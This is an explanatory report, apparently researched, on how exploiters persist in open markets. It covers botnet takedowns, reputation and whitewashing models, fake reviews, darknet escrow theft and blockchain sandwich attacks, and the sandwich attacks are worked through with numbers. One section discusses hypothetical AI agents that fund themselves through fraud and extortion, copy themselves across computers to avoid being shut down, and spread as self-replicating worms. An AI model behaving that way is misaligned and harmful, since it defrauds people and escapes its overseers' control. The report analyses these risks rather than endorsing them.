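Seizing servers typically disrupted operations for between six weeks and four months. Servers and web addresses are cheap to replace, and a seizure leaves the infected machines or paying customers in place. Removing infected machines from a botnet has a longer effect because the operators have to infect new ones, but few organisations can do it. Microsoft could because it already updated most of the affected computers, and police could because they controlled Emotet's servers. The American-led operation against Qakbot in 2023 also deleted malware from victims' computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers.

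The evidence on arrests is more mixed. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, summarising research by Collier and colleagues, reports that arrests reduced attacks for about two weeks. But John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas that success often depends on detaining the main people behind a botnet for a long time. Both could be right. Arresting one booter owner mostly helps competitors, because anyone with modest skills can open a booter. Few people can run a botnet like Emotet, although even there two arrests were not enough to stop it.

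Blocking customers' payments may have even longer-lasting effects. Earlier research cited by Collier and colleagues found that only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable.

Since the effects of purges fade, a market operator should spend more on detecting hijacked agents sooner. The operator also has to close the route the attacker used, or the same agents may soon be infected again.

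### Could AI agents sustain themselves?

People ran every botnet described here, but *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online essay, considers agents that might not need human operators. It describes a hypothetical, openly available agent that can earn slightly more than its computing costs when told to make as much money as possible. People would then have a reason to launch huge numbers of these agents, which might make more from fraud and extortion than from honest work. The author gives a roughly 35% chance that something like this will happen within a few years, and sees no way to undo it because the agents could copy themselves to any available computer.

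One response to the essay predicts that the agents would reach some kind of equilibrium, because too many would deprive each other of resources. Suppose the agents can together take 100,000 a day, and each costs 10 a day to run. New agents are profitable until there are 10,000, when each breaks even. If better defences halve what they can take, about 5,000 can survive. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, there could be 100,000 agents, but their total takings would stay the same unless the lower cost also let them reach new victims.

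Another response is that independent agents might not break even, since companies with cheaper computing could do the same work for less. Honest competition wouldn't eliminate the profits from fraud, but criminal groups and hostile states could also run agents more cheaply than a lone agent could run itself. Exploitative agents would then persist, but they would have owners whom police could arrest and whose payments banks could block.

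A third response is that there would be no equilibrium, because attackers and defenders would keep improving. The botnet record gives this some support, since Emotet went from over a million computers to none, partly recovered, and then vanished again. But total spam and total DDoS attacks were more resilient than any one botnet, returning to their old levels or higher after several takedowns. A lasting level of exploitation may therefore depend more on demand and available victims than on whether particular exploiters survive.

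The viruses that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied are a closer comparison for agents without owners, since they spread without anyone directing them. These viruses persisted for months after a remedy became available, but most strains eventually died out. An agent that could rewrite itself might last longer than a virus with fixed code. One commenter on the essay cites a laboratory demonstration of worms that use AI to adapt, and predicts that the first self-replicating worm based on a language model will appear outside the laboratory by July 2027.

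Computing power is the largest difference from earlier botnets. A hijacked webcam can send junk traffic, but it can't run a capable language model. Agents that rent computing power need a provider and a way to pay, so cutting off either could stop them. Agents that spread across hijacked computers would need neither, and if they had no central server they might be as hard to shut down as Sality. But running a language model takes up much of an ordinary computer's capacity, so owners would be more likely to notice it than they were to notice Srizbi, and the agent would have less time to spread.

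## Online marketplaces and reputation when new identities are cheap

Online marketplaces rely largely on reputation to keep strangers honest, and reputation works only if a bad record stays with the person who earned it. A seller can escape a bad record by whitewashing, which means dropping the old identity and returning under a new one. When new accounts are free, a banned seller is as hard to get rid of as a botnet whose operators can rent new servers. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once that look independent, for instance to praise its own goods.

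### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much honesty a market can sustain when names are free. In their model, a large number of players meet in random pairs, once per round, and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A player who cooperates earns | 1 | −1 |
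| A player who defects earns | 2 | 0 |

After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them. If that share is 10%, a player stays for ten rounds on average. Anyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

If names are permanent, punishing only offenders is enough to deter cheating. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. An offender must cooperate for one round while their partner defects. A cheat therefore gains an extra 1 in the current round but loses 2 in the next, which they have a 90% chance of reaching. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take a new name, look like a newcomer and earn 2 every round.

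Players could instead punish everybody by all defecting forever once anyone defects. A cheat can't escape this by changing names, and one who gains 1 by cheating loses the earnings from all later rounds, nine on average. But a single accidental defection would also end all trade, and a market of 10,000 players who each slip once in a thousand moves would have about ten slips per round. Temporary punishments fail too, because a market this large would almost always be undergoing one. A player who enjoys other people's losses could also shut down the market at will.

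Treating newcomers badly deters players from cheating and then starting again under a new name. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. With 10% turnover, established players have to defect in about 58% of these meetings. A newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 in the first round, while an established player earns 1.06, so a cheat who returns under a new name gives up 1.11 in the next round. Allowing for the 10% chance of leaving before then, the expected loss is 1, which cancels the gain from cheating.

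Honest newcomers pay for this, although they have done nothing wrong. Each time an established player defects on one, the established player gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2. If α is the share of players who leave each round, average earnings per round are

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is about 5% with 10% turnover and 11% with 20%.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage, as long as turnover is below 30%. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a good name worth keeping. The most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer earnings from newcomers to established players. Limiting newcomers to small trades until they have proved themselves is less efficient because the value of larger trades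 is lost.

Traders in real markets have imposed their own forms of dues, giving newcomers worse terms until they build a reputation. On eBay, some sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping but shipped to established buyers at once. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, whoever lacked a reputation had to send their card first.

Dues matter little to a long-lived agent, costing about 0.5 out of lifetime earnings of 10 in the example. An agent launched for a single job would expect to lose money and should stay out, unless it can trade under its owner's established name.

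### Entry fees and one name per person

A market can also charge for names directly. In the example, a fee of 1.11 would deter whitewashing, so established players could trust newcomers. If the market shared the fees among its members, nothing would be lost overall, but people might stay just to collect their share, and those who planned a short visit wouldn't get their money back.

If the market keeps the fees, a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats can also exclude poor players. Friedman and Resnick consider a market where a unit of money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. The fee must be about 111 to deter wealthy cheats, but a poor player expects to gain only 10 from a lifetime in the market, so no poor player would join, honest or not. A forfeitable deposit, which some AI agent registries use, burdens honest people less because they get it back, but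 it requires an authority to decide who has cheated.

Their other remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given market and that need not reveal who the person is. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with the analogy of a sealed envelope. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. An official checks the applicant's identity, which is written on the outside, confirms that the applicant has never applied before, and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the applicant has a certified pseudonym that the official has never seen.

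Players with ordinary names could still enter, but nobody would trust them, so everyone who meant to behave well would use certified names. In theory this restores almost full cooperation without keeping out the poor, but it requires someone who can tell people apart, and anyone who loses a good reputation by accident can't start again. Because AI agents are easy to copy, an agent's certificate would have to belong to the person or company running it.

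### When whitewashers take over

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when successful strategies spread. They began with tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a stranger and then copies that partner's last move. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5. A whitewasher cheats every time and then changes its name, so it always earns 5 from tit-for-tat players, who earn only 3 from each other. Whitewashers therefore spread. Lowering the probability that tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers doesn't stop this unless the probability reaches zero.

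Charging for names deters whitewashers if the price is high enough. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, tit-for-tat resists them when a name costs more than 2.22, which is the extra payoff of 2 from cheating divided by 0.9. The price must therefore rise with the amount a cheater can steal. A $5 registration fee deters somebody who could steal $2 per account, but not somebody who could steal $2,000.

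In a second model, players share information about each other. One player in each pair can give up some of their own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Honest players help partners with good records, and help strangers with some fixed probability. Whitewashers never help and always look like strangers. In the main version, honest players can win only if they help strangers less than half the time, and even that may not be enough. Feldman and Chuang note that the threshold depends on players' starting records. If everyone starts with a bad record, whitewashers always win.

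Distrust lowers earnings far more here than in Friedman and Resnick's market. Once the whitewashers are gone, average earnings are proportional to how often people help strangers, so a population that helps 10% of strangers gets a tenth of the possible gains. This happens because the scoring rule gives a bad record to any player who refuses a stranger, however sensible the refusal, and other honest players then refuse that player. In Friedman and Resnick's market, an established player can collect dues without damaging their own record. A rating system for agents would need a similar exception to avoid penalizing agents that are careful with strangers.

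In this model, honest players and whitewashers cannot stably coexist. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, all honest players' records are public, a generation lasts ten rounds on average, and honest players help 10% of strangers. By Feldman and Chuang's formula, honest players drive out whitewashers if they start above about 52% of the population and disappear if they start below that. A reputation system may therefore fail in a new market full of opportunists even if it would work well in an established one. An operator could reduce this risk by admitting known participants before strangers.

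### Many names at once

Dues and fees make whitewashing expensive, but a Sybil attacker may recover the cost by using many accounts together. A hundred accounts can rate each other highly and give a fraudulent seller a long history of positive reviews.

Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, summarises the main theoretical results. Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation formula that treats all participants alike is safe. An attacker could copy the whole pattern of honest accounts and their ratings of each other, and a formula that uses only this pattern can't distinguish the copy from the original.

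A formula can do better by starting from accounts that the market already trusts and giving weight to those they vouch for. But somebody has to choose the trusted accounts, and an honest newcomer with no connection to them starts with little standing. Limiting how many reviews each account may post doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can open more accounts. Prost notes that such limits work only if identities cost something.

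Prost proposes ranking participants by their weakest signal instead of their average, so that a lot of praise can't make up for a failure elsewhere. In simulations with synthetic data, networks of fake accounts lost rank unless the attack was small. But the rankings of honest accounts matched their quality less closely, so some good contributors would get less recognition than they deserved.

### Why good reputations fade

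Even when sellers can't change their identities, reputation may not keep them honest forever. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived ones, like a shopkeeper whose customers each buy once. The customers don't know whether the shopkeeper always provides good service on principle or does so only when it is profitable. They see the results but not the shopkeeper's effort, and results are sometimes bad by chance.

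In equilibrium, an opportunist who wants to pass as principled still cuts corners at least occasionally, and so leaves slightly more unhappy customers than a principled shopkeeper would. If customers were certain that even an opportunist would behave well today, they would put any bad result down to luck, and cutting corners would not hurt the opportunist's reputation.

Suppose a principled shopkeeper disappoints 5% of customers by accident and an opportunist disappoints 8%. If customers are 90% sure that a shopkeeper is principled, a single complaint lowers their confidence only to 85%, which makes opportunism tempting. But after 1,000 orders with 80 complaints, they are about 99.7% sure that the shopkeeper is an opportunist.

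The reputation is still valuable while it lasts. Under the conditions that Cripps and colleagues describe, a patient opportunist can earn nearly as much over the whole relationship as a seller who could credibly promise good service. Reputations can last, however, if customers observe behaviour perfectly or if good behaviour is in the seller's immediate interest. They can also last if sellers' characters change from time to time, because customers then never become certain what kind of seller they are dealing with.

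An AI agent changes whenever a developer updates the underlying model or an owner sells the account. Honest owners therefore have a continuing reason to prove that their agents are reliable, but an agent's old record may describe different software. Recent trades are better evidence than a lifetime average, and a market should probably treat an agent as partly new after a major update.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

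Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much sellers lose by starting without a reputation. Co-author John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had good feedback from more than 2,000 people. He created seven new seller accounts and prepared matched pairs of postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established account and the other under a new one. He offered the same service for both lots, so only the seller's reputation and the look of the listing differed.

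In the 198 usable pairs, his established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established account about 8.1% more, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 19%.

An 8% discount on sales under a new name is a weak deterrent. Suppose a seller takes $15 for a lot and keeps the goods, saving $10. After a ban, the seller would lose about $1.20 on each sale under a new name, so it would take nine sales for the fraud to become a net loss. It might take more, because the discount probably shrinks as the new account collects praise. A seller who plans only a few more sales would come out ahead.

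Buyers reacted even less to complaints. The researchers bought from some of the new accounts and left one or two negative comments, then had Swanson sell 35 more matched pairs. They found no effect on what buyers would pay. Yet past complaints did help predict later ones. Resnick and colleagues report that in one day's eBay sales from 1999, sellers with short, spotless records got a neutral or negative rating 0.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier blemish. Buyers may not have noticed the complaints, because the listing showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and they had to click to see more.

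Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found a much larger effect by following real eBay sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. The two studies are hard to compare, since one measured prices in a small experiment and the other measured sales. The eBay sellers may also have taken less care after losing a spotless record, because they had less to protect. That would explain both the falling sales and the faster negative ratings.

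Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and those about to leave received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some were probably exploiting a good reputation before abandoning it, while others may have left because their business was already failing. Friedman and Resnick's model leaves out the first group because its players never know when they will leave. An agent's owner often does know, for example when planning to shut the agent down. A market can limit the damage by holding back payment for the last few trades.

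### The market for fake reviews

Sellers can also buy a reputation. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, each with around 16,000 members and 568 review requests per day. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a commission, averaging $6.24.

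These reviews are hard to detect because real customers with purchase histories write them. The seller in effect rents other people's established identities instead of creating new ones, so verifying every reviewer's identity wouldn't stop the practice.

He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 products that used the groups. Average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20. After the recruiting stopped, ratings and sales fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products listed for fewer than 60 days, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after recruiting ended, which suggests that sellers weren't usually buying reviews to get good new products noticed.

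Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on competing products, so it was fairly good at finding the fakes, but slow. Half of the deleted reviews stayed up for at least 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The researchers did not see Amazon ban the sellers or move their products down in search results. A seller could therefore keep the profits from a campaign even if Amazon later removed every fake review.

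Fake reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar they spend, according to a working paper described in Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022). Amazon reported that it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, but that figure, like Google's count of blocked spam, doesn't include those that got through. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has allowed fines for businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews. Fines can penalize the company behind an account, but only if American courts can reach that company.

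### Darknet markets, where nobody can sue

Online drug markets are a harder test, because buyers and sellers hide their names and a cheated customer can't go to court. The best-known early example, Silk Road, ran from 2011 until the FBI closed it in October 2013. Customers reached it through Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, and paid in bitcoin.

Silk Road copied eBay's ratings and added escrow, in which the market holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. The computer scientist Nicolas Christin, who collected data from the site in 2011 and 2012, found that about 98% of ratings were positive. The share of honest deals may have been lower, since eBay ratings were also almost all positive and drug buyers can rarely test what they receive. Still, strangers traded there on a large scale without help from the law.

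Escrow works even when sellers can easily create new identities, because a seller who sends nothing isn't paid under any name. But when a buyer denies receiving a parcel, someone must decide who is lying. Escrow also ties up sellers' money, so trusted sellers often asked customers to release payment early. A good reputation therefore let a seller commit a much larger fraud. In 2012, a highly rated Silk Road seller called Tony76 took early payment for many orders and disappeared.

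Darknet markets also developed the remedies that theorists recommend. Silk Road charged for seller accounts, and later markets commonly required a deposit. Sellers used the same encryption key on several markets to prove they were the same person, so their reputation could outlast the market where they earned it. These practices reward sellers for keeping a name, but they don't stop a dishonest seller from starting again under a new one.

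Escrow also moves the temptation from sellers to the operator. In March 2015, the administrators of the Evolution market vanished with an estimated $12 million of customers' bitcoin. The operators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million in April 2019, shortly before German police arrested them. In March 2024, Incognito Market stopped customers from withdrawing their money, then threatened to publish their transaction records unless they paid.

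Market operators keep stealing the payments they hold because those payments can exceed the commission they expect to earn by staying open. Suppose a market takes a 4% commission and holds each payment for half a month. At any moment it holds half a month's sales, equal to 12.5 months of commission, whatever the market's size. An operator who expects the police or a rival to end the business within a year therefore gains by stealing the money now.

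Releasing payments after three days would cut the figure to 2.5 months, but would leave buyers less time to complain. Some markets offered a safer form of escrow, in which two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market operator) had to approve each payment, so the operator could not take the money alone. It was awkward to use and never became standard. AI agents could handle the extra steps, so this escrow may suit agent markets better than it suited drug markets.

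### When the platform profits from weak ratings

Legal platforms rarely steal customers' money, but their interests also differ from those of their users. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a platform that earns a commission on every sale, honest or not. An honest sale gives the buyer and the seller r each, where r is less than 1. In a dishonest sale, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. Sellers pay the commission out of these gains and gradually copy whichever type of seller earns more.

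The platform labels each seller good or bad, with errors. Let g be the share of honest sellers who get a good label and f the share of dishonest sellers who get one. If almost all sellers were honest, buyers would ignore the labels and dishonest sellers would multiply. If many were dishonest, buyers would avoid anyone with a bad label and honest sellers would recover. As long as the labels give honest sellers enough of an advantage, the market settles at a stable mixture in which

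share of dishonest sellers = r(1 − g) / (r(1 − g) + 1 − f).

With r = 0.85, g = 90% and f = 30%, about 11% of sellers are dishonest. Catching every dishonest seller, so that f is zero, lowers this only to 8%, while raising g to 99% lowers it to 1.2%. Buyers take a chance on badly rated sellers because some of them are honest, which keeps the dishonest ones in business. Under this model, a market that wants fewer dishonest sellers should take care not to give honest sellers bad ratings, which is easy to neglect in a campaign against fraud.

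But Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that when some honest sellers get bad labels, the platform's revenue rises as more dishonest sellers get good ones. If f doubles from 30% to 60% in the example, the share of dishonest sellers rises from 11% to 18%, but the share of visits that end in a sale also rises, from 91.8% to 92.4%. When accuracy is expensive, a platform may even profit from spending money to make its ratings less accurate. But if dishonest sellers get good labels too often, honest ones can no longer compete and buyers stop buying.

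The gain in this example is tiny, and it depends on the debatable assumption that buyers purchase from a badly rated seller half the time when they are indifferent, as they are at the resting point. If they instead buy at the rate that gives honest and dishonest sellers equal earnings, as a mixed equilibrium normally requires, doubling f reduces the share of visits that end in a sale from 93% to 87%, so the platform loses money by misleading its customers.

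A high commission also drives out honest sellers, who have thinner margins, unless accurate ratings bring them more customers. In the example, raising the commission from 0.45 to 0.72 lowers the largest workable f from 65% to 42%. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin conclude that a platform free to set its own commission often does best with a high commission and fairly accurate ratings, which benefits buyers at sellers' expense.

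Research on Amazon supports a milder version of the concern. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) estimated how shoppers respond to ratings they know may be false. In their simulations, fake reviews harm consumers, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and eventually harm the platform. Most of the harm to consumers comes from believing false reviews. Shoppers who distrust ratings in general also make worse choices, but sellers who can't rely on their ratings compete harder on price, which makes up for much of that loss.

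However, quietly removing fakes costs a platform more revenue in the short run than any other policy considered, according to UCLA Anderson Review's account of the same study. The platform loses the inflated sales, and shoppers who never hear about the removals don't become more trusting. The most profitable policy is to convince the public that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to keep that belief credible. An operator's announcements about enforcement are therefore weak evidence that a market is safe. Outsiders could learn more by making test purchases and comparing the results with the ratings.

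## Exploitative trading bots on public blockchains

Reputation restrains traders only when their partners can refuse to deal with them. On public blockchains, a bot can take money from people who never chose to trade with it. A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central owner, and anyone can open an account and have software trade through it. Some registries of AI agents also run on blockchains. The trading bots don't need a language model, but they show what happens in an open market where the exploiters are software. Researchers can count the attacks because the ledger records every completed trade.

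### How a sandwich attack works

Many blockchain traders buy from a pool, an automated exchange that holds two currencies and raises the price of whichever one people are buying. Each trade waits in a queue until someone adds it to the ledger in a batch called a block. On some networks, anyone can read the queue. In a sandwich attack, a bot detects a large purchase in the queue, buys the same currency first, waits for that purchase to push the price up, and then sells.

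Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, charges no fees, and sets its price so that the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. A trader who spends $10,000 would normally get 9,091 tokens at an average of $1.10. If a bot gets in first with $5,000, the trades go like this:

| Step | Money | Tokens | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot buys | pays $5,000 | 4,762 | $1.05 |
| Trader buys | pays $10,000 | 8,282 | $1.21 |
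| Bot sells | receives $5,971 | 4,762 | $1.25 |

The bot gains $971, and the trader gets 9% fewer tokens. A project outline from the University of Illinois (2025) compares the effect to a hidden fee on traders.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from May 2025 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. A trader spent 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO and received 157 million tokens instead of 167 million because a bot had bought first. The bot made about $128 on its two trades but kept only $4.32 after costs. About 96% of its gain went to the block builder, who decides the order of trades in a block.

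### How common the attacks are

Early research treated sandwich attacks as one of several ways to profit from the order of trades. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, modelled how bots bid against each other for an earlier place in that order. Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, studied 32 months of data, and *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023) gives their total for extracted value as $540.54 million. This figure overstates exploitation because it includes arbitrage, which profits from price differences between exchanges and often harms nobody. Qin and colleagues also warned that a large enough opportunity would make it profitable to rewrite recent entries in the ledger, which would harm everyone who relies on it.

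Ethereum had an average of more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day from October 2022 to September 2024, according to data in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering*. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition and found 1.79 million attacks on trades in Ethereum's public queue from July 2023 to June 2026, or about 1,600 a day. Attacks fell sharply over that period. Only 195 bots carried them out, and the two busiest made two thirds of the attacks.

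These counts depend heavily on which bots qualify as exploiters. Heimbach and colleagues include a bot only if sandwiches make up at least 25% of its trades. Raising the cutoff to 33% would reduce the total from 1.79 million to 0.76 million, almost entirely because it would exclude the busiest bot, for which sandwiches make up 29.3% of trades. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* that most apparent sandwiches on networks built on top of Ethereum were accidental by-products of other trading, with a median profit near zero.

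Dollar estimates can be less accurate. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* describes a public dashboard that reported a $1.79 million loss on a $1.44 swap because the token was hardly traded. Three such swaps accounted for about 99% of one month's estimated bot profits.

The number of attacks also doesn't show how likely a bot is to attack a given trade. Blocks that Ethereum publishes and then discards, usually because they arrived late, provide a rough estimate. Publication reveals the private trades in these blocks before they enter a later block. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private trades exposed this way, and bots sandwiched 2,875 of them, or about 5%. Most trades are probably too small, or have too tight a price limit, to be worth attacking.

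### Bots that outbid each other

If one bot can make $100 from a waiting trade and a rival can make $96, the first has to offer the block builder slightly more than $96 to win, so it keeps less than $4. Builders also bid to have their block added to the ledger, so much of the money goes to validators, the network members who choose among the blocks.

Trades exposed in discarded blocks show how much this competition matters. Some also appeared in the public queue, where many bots could see them. Fees took 76% of the gross profit from attacks on these trades, and the median attack earned one cent. Other trades were visible only to bots that monitored discarded blocks. Fees took 11% of the gross profit from attacks on those trades, and the median attack earned $37. These figures cover fewer than half of the attacks, because the researchers could not assign costs to the rest.

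Competition of this kind is a form of frequency dependence, since each new bot reduces what the others keep. Suppose bots can take a total of $10,000 a day from waiting trades, and each bot costs $20 a day to run. As many as 445 bots can cover their costs if they pay 11% of that total in fees, but only 120 can if they pay 76%. Traders lose $10,000 a day either way, so competition can drive out most of the bots without reducing traders' losses. In the invented market that settles at 10%, by contrast, honest agents gain when exploiters become rarer.

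For the same reason, banning a few bots would achieve little. The remaining bots would exploit the same victims and pay slightly less in fees. The people who decide the order of trades also have a reason to tolerate sandwich attacks, like the platform in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model that earns commission on dishonest sales.

The number of bots is a poor guide to how strongly they compete. Heimbach and colleagues counted 8,631 bots on another blockchain, Solana, yet these bots paid only 10% of their gross profit in fees. The researchers counted each wallet as a separate bot, so there may be far fewer operators. The bots may also see different trades, which would give them less reason to outbid each other.

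### Private routes on Ethereum

The obvious defence is to keep a trade out of the public queue. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how Robinson and Konstantopoulos tried to rescue money from a faulty program on Ethereum in 2020, but a bot copied their transaction and took the money first. In a later rescue, people saved $9.6 million by sending the transaction directly to a company that produced blocks.

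Ordinary traders can now use similar private routes, and being attacked often persuades them to switch. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that 40% of victims moved to private routes within 60 days. The share of Ethereum swaps passing through the public queue fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026.

Some attacks followed. In November and December 2024, Mancino and Rezzoli counted 2,932 attacks on private trades, which cost victims about $409,000. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer, partly because gaps in the public record had made some public trades look private. They also studied five other networks that have some protection against these attacks:

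| Network | Whom traders must trust | Attacks on protected trades, July 2023 to June 2026 | Bots | Fees as share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, private routes | Block builders, and sometimes auction operators and bidders | 30,607 | 7 | 59% |
| Solana | Validators who will produce the next blocks | 28.0 million | 8,631 | 10% |
| Tron | Block producers, to process trades in order of arrival | 38,567 | 12 | 29% |
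| Base | One operator that orders all trades | 1,889 | 4 | 20% |
| Arbitrum | One operator that orders all trades | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | Validators who will produce the next blocks | 0 | 0 | – |

Exploitation on Ethereum therefore seems to have fallen, with only some of it moving from public to private trades. Over the three years, there were less than 2% as many attacks on private trades as on public ones, although most swaps were private by the end. But attacks on private trades are harder to detect, because the bot's two trades are often far apart or in different blocks. A single operator also appears to have run all seven bots, replacing one with the next, so counting bots would make this market look more competitive than it is.

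Private routes require traders to trust new intermediaries. Some routes run auctions in which bidders see details of a waiting trade and compete to trade immediately after it, returning part of their profit to the trader. The auctions forbid sandwich attacks, but 63% of the victims of attempted private attacks appear in the records of at least one auction. Some auctions hide part of each trade, but a bidder who watches two auctions can sometimes combine the details each one reveals.

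Another auction, Blink, shows approved bidders everything, so it relies on vetting them and on their good conduct. From August 2025, Blink appears in the records for 86% of the victims whom the researchers could link to any auction. That doesn't prove the attacker got the information from Blink, because the same trades may have leaked elsewhere.

Heimbach and colleagues examined 31,259 victims and found that, as far as the data showed, 62% had no profitable follow-up trade to offer bidders, so they took this risk with no prospect of a rebate. An auction could protect such traders by not showing their trades to anyone.

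### Protection that bots got around

Tron keeps its queue public but processes trades in order of arrival, so a bot can't pay to go first, though it can still win by being faster. Tron's operators claim that the rule blocks about 98% of front-running and that most remaining attempts fail. Heimbach and colleagues dispute this because the 12 bots they found succeeded in 74–96% of their attacks. However, a bot that arrives too late doesn't complete a sandwich, so its attempt isn't counted, and these success rates don't measure how many attempts the rule blocks.

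On Base, one bot seems to have attacked trades it couldn't see. Three wallets bought a new token roughly every two minutes, spending a similar amount each time, and the bot bought just before the next purchase was due. It made only $206 before fees from 239 attacks. AI agents that trade on a fixed schedule could be attacked the same way, even if their pending trades are hidden.

Solana has the longest record of defences against exploitative bots and of the bots' responses. Until March 2024, the infrastructure company Jito let bots see trades waiting to be processed by some of the validators. Attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day just before Jito closed this feed, then dropped abruptly. They soon rose again, averaging 46,000 a day between June 2024 and February 2025.

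Solana's funders then targeted the validators that seemed to be helping the bots. In June 2024, the Solana Foundation withdrew funds it had placed with these validators, and two large investment pools did the same in February and October 2025. Blocks from validators with unusually many attacks contained 50% of all attacks while the Jito feed was running, but only 2% after the last withdrawal. The total settled at around 20,000 attacks a day, less than half the 2024 level but still far more than on Ethereum. Bots had also changed their methods, and 96% of sandwiches now spanned more than one block.

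Max Resnick of Anza, which develops Solana's software, credits the decline to better software rather than the blacklists, according to Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks ‘way down’*. The software now sends each trade to fewer validators, so a dishonest one sees fewer trades. A banned validator, like a banned seller, may be able to return under a new identity. The blacklists and the software changes came over the same period, so the fall in attacks alone can't show which mattered more.

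Victims are now concentrated among users of a few trading applications. One application, Axiom, accounted for over 37% of victims from the second quarter of 2025 onwards, at least 13 times its share of trading. The ratio roughly halves if the count excludes sandwich attacks with several possible victims. Axiom marked 98.5% of its victims' trades with an instruction not to front-run them, but the instruction applies only to trades sent through one channel. The application may be leaking trades, or its users may buy thinly traded tokens that are attractive to attackers.

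### Price limits and batch auctions

A trader can also limit the damage without trusting anyone, by setting the worst price they will accept. Suppose the trader in the worked example cancels the purchase unless it brings at least 99% of the expected 9,091 tokens. The bot can then spend only about $528 before the trader's purchase, and its gain drops from $971 to $110. If fees exceed $110, the attack loses money. But the purchase also fails whenever the price moves by more than 1% for ordinary reasons, as it often does for thinly traded tokens.

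Batch auctions remove the advantage of going first by giving every trade in a short period the same price. Helius' *Solana MEV Report* describes a related design, still experimental, in which no trade gets a better price than the pool offered at the start of the period. Under this design, the bot in the example could sell its 4,762 tokens for no more than $1 each and would lose at least $238. But a bot that buys in one period and sells in the next could still profit, at the risk that somebody else sells first. Most bots on Solana already spread their attacks across blocks.

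Encrypting trades until their order is fixed would hide them from bots and block producers. Heimbach and colleagues point out that an application could still leak a trade before encrypting it.

### Traps and the law

Some people make money by trapping the bots. In June 2026, someone trapped Jaredfromsubway, one of the best-known sandwich bots, and took about $7.5 million, as Torpey (2026) reports in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*. Traps make exploitation riskier, as does the loss of 8 when two exploiters meet in the first invented market. A bot that clears $10 per attack would lose money overall if more than one target in 750,000 were a trap of this size. But the person who sets the trap keeps the money, so the bot's earlier victims recover nothing.

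Traps don't seem to have deterred bot operators for long. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used one to take $25 million from trading bots in 12 seconds. Ethereum still averaged thousands of sandwich attacks a day over a period that included that month.

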